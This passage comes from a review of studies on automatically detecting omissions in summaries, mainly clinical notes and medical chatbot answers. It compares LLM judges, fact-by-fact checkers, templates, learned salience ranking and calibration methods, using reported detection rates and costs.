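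The fourth step, flagging a note if any critical fact is absent, caught more omissions than flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts. With the same verdicts and false alarms fixed at 2.1%, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging a low share caught 7.6%. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Pyramid scores have the same weakness.

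On the full set of notes, the system caught 24.6% of those with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. GEPA's prompt did better once the model could reason at length before answering, and a single call then caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The false alarms were only 3 and 7 notes out of 112, so the difference between those two rates could easily be chance, but the difference in detection is probably real. For omissions graded critical, the detection rates were 39.7% for the system and 58.9% for the single call.

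The single call costs about 5 cents a note and the longer system 45 cents, but the longer system's flags are more useful because each one identifies the missing fact. The single call returns only a score, so a clinician who sees a 9 out of 10 still has to reread the transcript to find what is missing. The longer system also needs a separate judge for added content. Ranking notes by the share of facts present scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, since an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note.

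Neither method finds most omissions. Their detection rates are roughly similar to those of the physicians who reviewed drafted messages, though the physicians' task was different.

### How much of the gain comes from the list?

Unlike a simple judge, a judge that checks each fact separately has a list of facts and must give a verdict on each one. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fox and colleagues gave a simple judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score. They also let some of the judges reason, to test whether the advantage came only from thinking time. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions from the 47 unseen consultations.

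| Judge | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's prompt to list the facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| A verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 | – |

Without reasoning, the list raised the score from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the distance to 0.786. The separate verdicts account for the rest. The estimate is rough because the judge with the list ran only once and the plain judge's runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. Still, a list alone wouldn't be enough, because the judge with the list used only four different scores for all 198 notes, so a missing fact often had no effect on the score.

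However, the separate verdicts require a list that somebody has already made. The control shows how much a judge gains from seeing that list.

Splitting up the task does not always help. G-Eval also breaks the judgement into parts, but each part is another open question about the entire note, and it scored 0.568, no better than a plain judge. A longer list seems to help only up to a point. A judge with a 25-item checklist scored 0.647 on the full set, and one with about 62 facts scored 0.817, but on the unseen consultations 62 facts worked about as well as 39. The judge with 62 facts also flagged 98.7% of the intact notes under its ordinary rule, because no reasonable note contains everything on a list that long.

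Reasoning helped more than anything else the researchers tried on judges that give one overall score. It raised the plain judge from 0.570 to 0.670, which matches the 0.669 of GEPA's prompt with the same reasoning. This weakens the evidence that the single call works because of the instruction to list the facts, since a reasoning model may go through them without being told to. GEPA's prompt had the advantage that the model gave nearly every intact note exactly 10, which made "flag anything below 10" a usable rule. Nobody tested whether the plain prompt with reasoning would allow a similar rule.

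### Facts that appear twice

Both methods fail almost completely when the note also states the missing fact elsewhere. The longer system caught none of the 57 such notes, and the single call caught four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

Suppose a note no longer lists a penicillin allergy under "Allergies" but still mentions it in the treatment plan. This is arguably not an omission, because the note still states the fact. A coverage checker should mark it as present, and a judge that doesn't flag it would be right. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs in their collection the remaining mention is under a different heading, so a reader who looks only where the fact belongs will miss it. That is a real risk in a medical record, but the problem is where the note puts the fact. If these 57 notes don't count as omissions, the detection rates rise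 to 30.5% for the longer system and 44.1% for the single call.

### How far the results can be trusted

The most important limit on the simple judges' scores of 0.50 to 0.63 is that Fox and colleagues turned reasoning off and kept the answers short. They thought this matched the budgets of companies that check large numbers of notes. Reasoning closed almost half of the gap between these scores and 0.786, but it also improved the detection of added content, so the judges were still worse at detecting omissions.

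The researchers also repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, which was still much better at finding added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But with one of the designs, it caught about 20% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%. None of the eight GPT judges came close to this. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the Gemini model caught 22.1% of the omissions when it checked fact by fact and 16.5% when it gave a single overall score. The Gemini service doesn't allow users to turn reasoning off, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement over the GPT judges.

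A second concern is that the detector and the benchmark both begin with a model listing facts from the transcript, so the detector might succeed only because it reproduces the benchmark's definition of an omission. Fox and colleagues offer several replies. A different fact-by-fact judge, with its own prompts and another model writing its list, scored 0.801 on the same notes. The method for listing facts also recovers nearly everything that human authors had written down. And when the detector and a simple judge gave different verdicts on ten notes, a physician who didn't know which was which agreed with the detector every time, though the physician was one of the paper's authors. These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on a particular prompt or model. Some circularity remains, because every judge that lists facts relies on the same assumption as the benchmark, that a good note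 contains the facts on such a list.

Notes from commercial products are a better test. The researchers ran their methods on 261 of them, including 87 in which an earlier audit had verified an omission. The longer system flagged 45 of the 87 (51.7%), and in 34 of those it named the fact that the audit had found missing. But it also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found nothing wrong, and the single call flagged 44.2% of them. Some of those flags may be correct, since the audit could have missed omissions. After the researchers reset the threshold on these notes, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of those in which the audit had found nothing wrong. A clinic would therefore have to set its own threshold using notes that somebody had already checked carefully.

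The researchers work for Composo, which builds evaluation software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that their own design works better. But they also reported that Composo's existing judge scored 0.518 on omissions, and they have released the benchmark, prompts and judgements so others can check the results.

### Judging answers to patients

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, used a different task and also found that judges were poor at recognising missing content. The judges read chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions and decided whether each answer left out anything a patient needed for safety. The researchers compared three models and three kinds of scoring instructions on 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed and 1,281 from HealthBench, a large public test of medical chatbots.

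The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where random scoring would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinic would still have to send more than 90% of all answers to a clinician, so the judge would save almost no work.

AUC is a harder test than paired discrimination because the two answers being compared usually concern different questions. In the study of clinical notes, the best simple judge scored 0.634 on paired discrimination and 0.575 on AUC. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they might appear from their separate ranges.

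Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag many more answers. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that this moved the threshold without improving discrimination, which is mostly right but not in every case. For one judge based on Llama 3.3, examples raised AUC on HealthBench from 0.53 to 0.63. Without them, that judge had given nearly every answer a passing mark on a three-point scale, so its scores could show little discrimination. For GPT-5 Mini, examples lowered the corresponding AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

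When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and a list of conditions that make it unsafe. Both requests seem reasonable, and human checkers have the same difficulty when they disagree about importance. But if a developer used the judge's comments to revise the answer automatically, the patient still wouldn't get the clinician's warning. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, also one of the three judges, compared the reasons.

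The study also allows an unplanned comparison between checklists written by clinicians and checklists written by a model. One method used a checklist for each question and counted how many items the answer covered. For HealthBench, clinicians had written the checklists, and the judges' AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. For the other collection, a model wrote them, using checklists for two similar questions as a guide, and AUC was only 0.50 or 0.51. The high figures are inflated, as DeLucia and colleagues point out, because GPT-4.1 had used the same clinicians' checklists to decide which HealthBench answers were complete. They do still show that different models agree well about whether an answer contains a given item. The low figures suggest that a checklist doesn't help if it lists the wrong items, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

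### A study in which asking directly worked

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of a set of source texts:

- split the sources and the answer into single statements, then test whether the answer's statements imply those in the sources;
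- write questions about the texts, answer each one from the sources and from the answer under test, and compare the results;
- give a model everything at once and ask it directly which facts the answer covers and which it misses.

The direct method had the best average result. With Llama 4, its scores agreed with what the researchers knew about each answer 85% of the time, while the question method reached at most 81%. When people examined the results for 50 answers, they judged 88% of the direct method's outputs fully correct, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the single-statement method.

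The direct method worked best on WikiContradict, the collection that all 50 of those answers came from. On the other collection, ConflictBank, the question method was clearly better with three of the five models and the direct method with only one. The sources there were long, and Dejl and colleagues noticed that the direct method sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words. The direct method's performance also depended more on which model was used.

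The complicated methods have more steps that can go wrong. Testing single statements did worst, probably because the model saw each pair of statements without the surrounding text. This is good evidence against splitting a task into pieces too small to understand, but it doesn't contradict the advice to list the facts, because the direct method also lists them. It returns one list of covered facts and one of missing facts, which a model can't produce without going through the sources fact by fact. The method is more like GEPA's prompt than like a judge that gives a note 8 out of 10.

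The task was also easier because the user's question determined which facts were relevant, and the missing fact often conflicted with something in the answer, which gave the model a clue where to look. The sources contradicted one another, and each answer drew on a known selection of them, so an answer might give one of two conflicting dates and ignore the other.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Their designs also differ in ways that would make omissions easier or harder to find.

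| Study and method | What the model compares the text with | How it knows what matters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The complete original | Every line counts | The missing lines |
| Dejl and colleagues, direct method | Source texts | A question narrows the choice | Lists of covered and missing facts |
| Fox and colleagues, simple judges | A transcript | It must decide for itself | One verdict or score |
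| Fox and colleagues, fact by fact | A transcript | An earlier step lists and grades the facts | A verdict on each fact |
| DeLucia and colleagues, scoring judges | No source, only the patient's question | General instructions | One score with an explanation |

Judges did worst when they had to decide what was important and report the result as one score. The medical chatbot study was also harder because no document contained the missing advice. Judges had to think of it from general medical knowledge, much as reviewers in Chen and colleagues' experiments had to recall missing synonyms. The models also differed, and most of the poor results come from older or smaller models, or from models with reasoning turned off.

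This pattern supports the argument that a checker has to repeat part of the writer's work. A model found more omissions when a user's question, a clinician's checklist or its own list of facts from the transcript first established what the text should contain. The support is limited, though, because most of the measured gain in the medical notes came from giving a separate verdict on each fact. Listing 38 facts is also only a small part of what the writer of a short summary must do. That writer has to choose which facts to leave out, while the intact notes had room for 95% of them.

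Grading the facts is closer to a writer's selection, and the detector depended on it. When the researchers let the longer system also flag missing facts that were only "supporting", detection rose to 59.0%, but the system also flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because so many good notes leave out such facts. Most of the 45 cents spent per note went on this preparation, with 19% for listing the facts and 71% for auditing and grading them. The remaining tenth or so paid for everything else, including checking whether the note contained the facts.

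## Can the judgement of importance be made in advance?

Most of the work done by the longer of Fox and colleagues' two detectors was deciding which facts mattered, and it had to repeat this for every consultation. If somebody could make that judgement once and reuse it, the checker would only have to match facts against the summary. Researchers and hospitals have tried several ways of doing this. Each takes its judgement of importance from a different source, and that source largely determines which omissions it can find.

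### Templates and required fields

The simplest way to judge importance in advance is to use a form. Its designers decide what every summary of a certain kind must contain, and the checker looks for gaps. Jha, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Structured MRI Reporting Template*, compared 30 free-text reports on rectal cancer scans with 30 that radiologists wrote after their hospital introduced a template. On average, the free-text reports contained 58.6% of the items on a checklist, and the template reports contained 91.3%. The radiologists were describing images rather than summarising a text, but they too had to choose what to mention. Some of the gain was almost inevitable, since the template presumably included much the same items as the checklist.

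A required field is also useful when the answer is no. If a free-text report doesn't mention whether the tumour has invaded nearby blood vessels, a surgeon can't tell whether the radiologist looked and found nothing or never considered it.

But doctors can fill in a field carelessly, and they may leave out whatever has no field. *Assessing the impact of the introduction of an electronic hospital discharge system* found that discharge summaries became 14.3 percentage points more complete after a hospital added mandatory fields, although doctors could get past a field by typing "." or "None". The new form had no field for the date the doctor completed the record, and the share of summaries with that date fell from 99% to 3%.

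A report can omit a finding even when the template has a field for it. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018), a radiologist used a template to report on the scans of 60 patients with brain tumours, then compared these reports with colleagues' earlier free-text ones. The template reports were more complete overall, but they missed a small benign nerve tumour, an aneurysm and a small stroke, although the template had fields for tumours, blood vessels and the type of scan that shows strokes. Bink and colleagues suggest that completing the template may make the job feel finished. A junior doctor interviewed for *How can communication to GPs at hospital discharge be improved?* similarly worried that a standard template "implies you don't have to think as much as you should".

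Some fields leave the judgement of importance to whoever fills them in. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires six components in a discharge summary. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* includes "significant findings" in its list of the six, but both the writer and the checker still have to decide which findings are significant. *One template does not fit all* notes that general standards can miss information specific to a condition, such as the trend in creatinine (a measure of kidney function) in a patient with acute kidney injury. Adding a field for every condition would make the form very long, and family doctors already complain of irrelevant detail in summaries.

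The 46-question checklist that Dasula and colleagues tested has the same limits. They warn that a summary could satisfy every item and still misrepresent what happened to the patient. Even with the questions chosen in advance, the models had difficulty answering them. A clinician rated the 50 summaries 79.0% complete on average, while the 11 models' averages ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%. A hospital using these models would therefore receive many reports of gaps that the clinician didn't see.

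### Learning from past summaries

A template asks the same questions about every patient. OmitEHR, the system that Lin and colleagues built, also settles much of the question of importance in advance, but its selection varies with the patient's record:

1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes of 5,000 past admissions with the clinician's summary of the same stay. It labels the sentence as directly included, indirectly related or unrelated.
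2. A much smaller language model trains on 3,500 of these admissions. It learns to predict which sentences are included or related.
3. For a new patient, the small model scores every sentence in the notes, and the software keeps the 100 with the highest scores.
4. A larger model checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100. The software reports the ones it doesn't cover.

The larger model doesn't judge importance, and it checks 100 sentences however long the record is. Screening a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model. Having the same model score every sentence for importance costs about six times as much. Labelling the old admissions cost $678, but a hospital would pay that only once.

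Lin and colleagues tested the ranking on 750 admissions that the small model hadn't seen. Their main measure was AUROC (the same as AUC), which here is the probability that a salient sentence scores higher than a non-salient one. A sentence counted as salient if GPT-5-mini had labelled it as included in the clinician's summary or related to it.

| How the method ranks sentences | AUROC | Share of salient sentences in the top 100 |
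|---|---|---|
| Longest first | 0.593 | 36.0% |
| By vocabulary | 0.767 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judges importance | 0.806 | 51.9% |
| OmitEHR, each sentence separately | 0.825 | 51.9% |
| OmitEHR, with the surrounding record | 0.828 | 52.2% |

The figures in the last column look low partly because the average record had about 220 salient sentences, far more than a list of 100 can hold. Lin and colleagues also counted only directly included sentences and retrained the system to find them. The retrained system's top 100 contained 78.5% of these sentences, while GPT-5-mini's contained 57.7%.

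Giving the small model the surrounding record improved AUROC by only 0.003. This may not contradict the argument that a checker needs the whole record to judge any one sentence, because the simpler version already used some context, such as how often a sentence recurred and when in the stay it was written. Cases in which one sentence changes the importance of another, such as a normal test result after an alarming one, may also be too rare to affect an average over 446,000 sentences.

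GPT-5-mini's labels are less reliable than the precise scores make them look. Two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.647, while GPT-5-mini agreed with them at only 0.454 and 0.414. The clinicians and the model were judging how a finished summary reflected a given sentence, not how important the sentence was. When Lin and colleagues used the clinicians' labels to score the rankings of the same 300 sentences, OmitEHR's AUROC was 0.820 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.857, a difference that could be due to chance. OmitEHR's small lead in the table may therefore come from learning the quirks of GPT-5-mini's labels.

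### What the clinicians confirmed

The two clinicians' review of reported omissions in 25 summaries is better evidence for the system. For each summary, they judged ten candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a full model pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini scored importance, without knowing which system had produced which. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates, compared with 3.3 of the pipeline's, and both confirmed 2.8, compared with 0.7. The two systems did about equally well on their top candidate, but OmitEHR did better further down the list. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

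When clinicians rejected OmitEHR's candidates, they said the content was unimportant in 82% of cases and already covered by the summary in 37%, sometimes giving both reasons. Even after learning from thousands of summaries, the system made more mistakes about importance than about coverage, though both were common.

The review measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The system cannot report a fact ranked outside the top 100, because that fact never reaches the coverage check. The candidates included no decoys, and each came with a short explanation written by a model, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed a harmless omission if it came with a plausible explanation.

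A more basic limit is that past summaries set the standard. Training on thousands of them evens out individual oversights, much as the pyramid method does by taking its weights from several writers, but it preserves habits that the writers share. If clinicians at a hospital rarely mention how a patient will manage at home, the system will learn to rank sentences about this low and will tend to miss the same omission in an AI-written summary. To change this habit, the hospital would need to train the system on new examples.

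The system also treats "indirectly related" sentences as covered. A summary that mentions a treatment but leaves out its timing can therefore pass, even if the timing matters.

### Choosing how much to show the reviewer

Lin and colleagues chose the cut-off of 100 themselves. The software in *CARE* flags sentences that GPT-5-mini scores as both important and probably missing, and it uses a statistical test to set the cut-offs for the two scores. Using example summaries in which GPT-5 has marked the omissions, it tries pairs of cut-offs, starting with the most lenient. It stops when the test can no longer confirm that, on average, the share of a document's omissions that go unflagged is within a chosen limit of 15%. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that flags the fewest sentences.

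The two cut-offs have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance cut-off first and then added an untested coverage cut-off, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%. The coverage cut-off had removed real omissions because GPT-5-mini scored them as at least partly covered.

With both set together, the flags included about nine-tenths of the omissions on GPT-5's lists. But for long sources, the software had to flag most of the text to do this.

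| Source | Average sentences | Share flagged for review |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26% |
| Consultations | 52 | 29% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 62% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% |
| Notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 66% |

A clinician checking a discharge summary would have to look at about 236 of 359 sentences, which doesn't save much reading. A limit on the average also allows failures in many individual documents. In the three collections of long documents, between 56% and 94% of the documents had at least one omission that the software hadn't flagged.

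The statistical guarantee applies only to what GPT-5 labels as an omission. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the consultations, an average of 6.7% of omissions went undetected by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, the latter exceeding the 15% limit. A hospital could calibrate the system on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to decide whose labels to use.

### Starting from what the summary is for

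Another approach is to fix the summary's purpose in advance and have a model judge which facts matter for it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) examines summaries of the part of a clinical note that records what the patient reported. Doctors often use this part to list possible diagnoses, so *MED-OMIT* weights each missing fact by its effect on that list.

GPT-4 extracts the facts from a consultation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It then classes each fact as critical (weight 1), important (0.5) or other (0.1). It also groups facts that point to the same underlying process in a diagnosis, and each fact gets a uniqueness score of 1 divided by the size of its group. The penalty for a summary is

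**the sum, over all omitted facts, of the larger of weight and uniqueness**

Suppose a patient has a fever, a headache and chills, and also mentions loving iceberg lettuce. The three symptoms all suggest inflammation, so each has a uniqueness of 1/3. The lettuce would normally be trivial, but if it is the only fact that points to infection with listeria, a bacterium found in food, its uniqueness is 1. A summary that leaves out the chills (classed as important) and the lettuce (classed as other) gets a penalty of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

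This method can pick up an unusual fact that no template covers and few past summaries contain. But GPT-4 first has to identify listeria as a possibility, and it still has to assess every fact in every consultation. The designers settled only the purpose in advance, and a different purpose would need different weights. A penicillin allergy, for example, may hardly affect the diagnosis but could be vital when the doctor chooses a treatment.

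Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with GPT-4 on whether the summary had left a fact out in 80.0% of cases, and on the fact's importance in 89.3%. The doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating and could leave it unchanged, but they answered the coverage question without seeing GPT-4's answer, so the higher agreement on importance may not mean that importance is easier to judge. Neither figure is corrected for chance.

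### Flagging whatever looks different

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, EmbedKDECheck, that doesn't judge importance. It represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers and looks for words in the source that are far in meaning from every word in the summary. If the source says that a patient had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, and the summary says only that the patient had surgery, the program picks out "hepatectomy" and "infection". It runs on an ordinary computer, so a hospital doesn't have to send records elsewhere.

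On synthetic French medical reports, the program reached an F1 of 0.91 at telling complete summaries from incomplete ones, while methods using GPT-4 scored 0.80 to 0.85. But the incomplete summaries were made from reports with about half their sentences removed at random. A program can detect such a large gap without measuring the importance of what is missing. Oukelmoun and colleagues explain that removing fewer sentences often produced only minor omissions or none, and acknowledge that the program may have difficulty with subtle omissions.

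When Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted it to English and tested it on summaries that lacked a single fact, its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. The adaptation may have been worse than the original. But a good summary drops most of its source, so a method that ignores importance cannot tell a harmful omission from a reasonable one. In the footbridge report, the paint and the limit of ten people are equally far from anything in the teacher's summary.

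### When somebody else has chosen the fact

A checker who already knows which fact to look for can still go wrong, so selecting the important facts is not the only difficulty. Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method, COVERAGE-TRACE, is given a fact and measures how much the summary's probability falls when that fact changes in the source. Its AUROC was only 0.764 to 0.825, and the single-replacement version's AUROC fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 to about 0.6 after the correction for rewording.

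One example shows why the correction matters. Replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly distinguished the summary that contained the fact from the one that didn't. But replacing it with "straightforward", which means almost the same, also changed the summaries' probabilities. So some of the method's apparent success comes from the change in wording rather than the change in fact.

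These scores understate what current models can do, because the method needs access to a model's word probabilities and the largest of the four models had only 14 billion parameters. Twelve of the 80 test pairs were faulty, though leaving them out barely changed the scores. Stronger checkers also make mistakes. GPT-4o withheld full credit for a third of the facts that NIST assessors found in answers, and the clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study disagreed about how a summary reflected 57 of 300 sentences.

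Many of the test cases would be difficult for a person too. In one pair, the complete summary says that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and the incomplete one says "a large share". In another, "two years" becomes "several years". Whether the vaguer version covers the fact depends on how much precision the reader needs. "The bridge has a limit on numbers" might be enough for somebody crossing alone, but a teacher with thirty pupils needs to know that the limit is ten. So even after somebody has chosen the facts, the checker may still have to judge how much detail each one needs.
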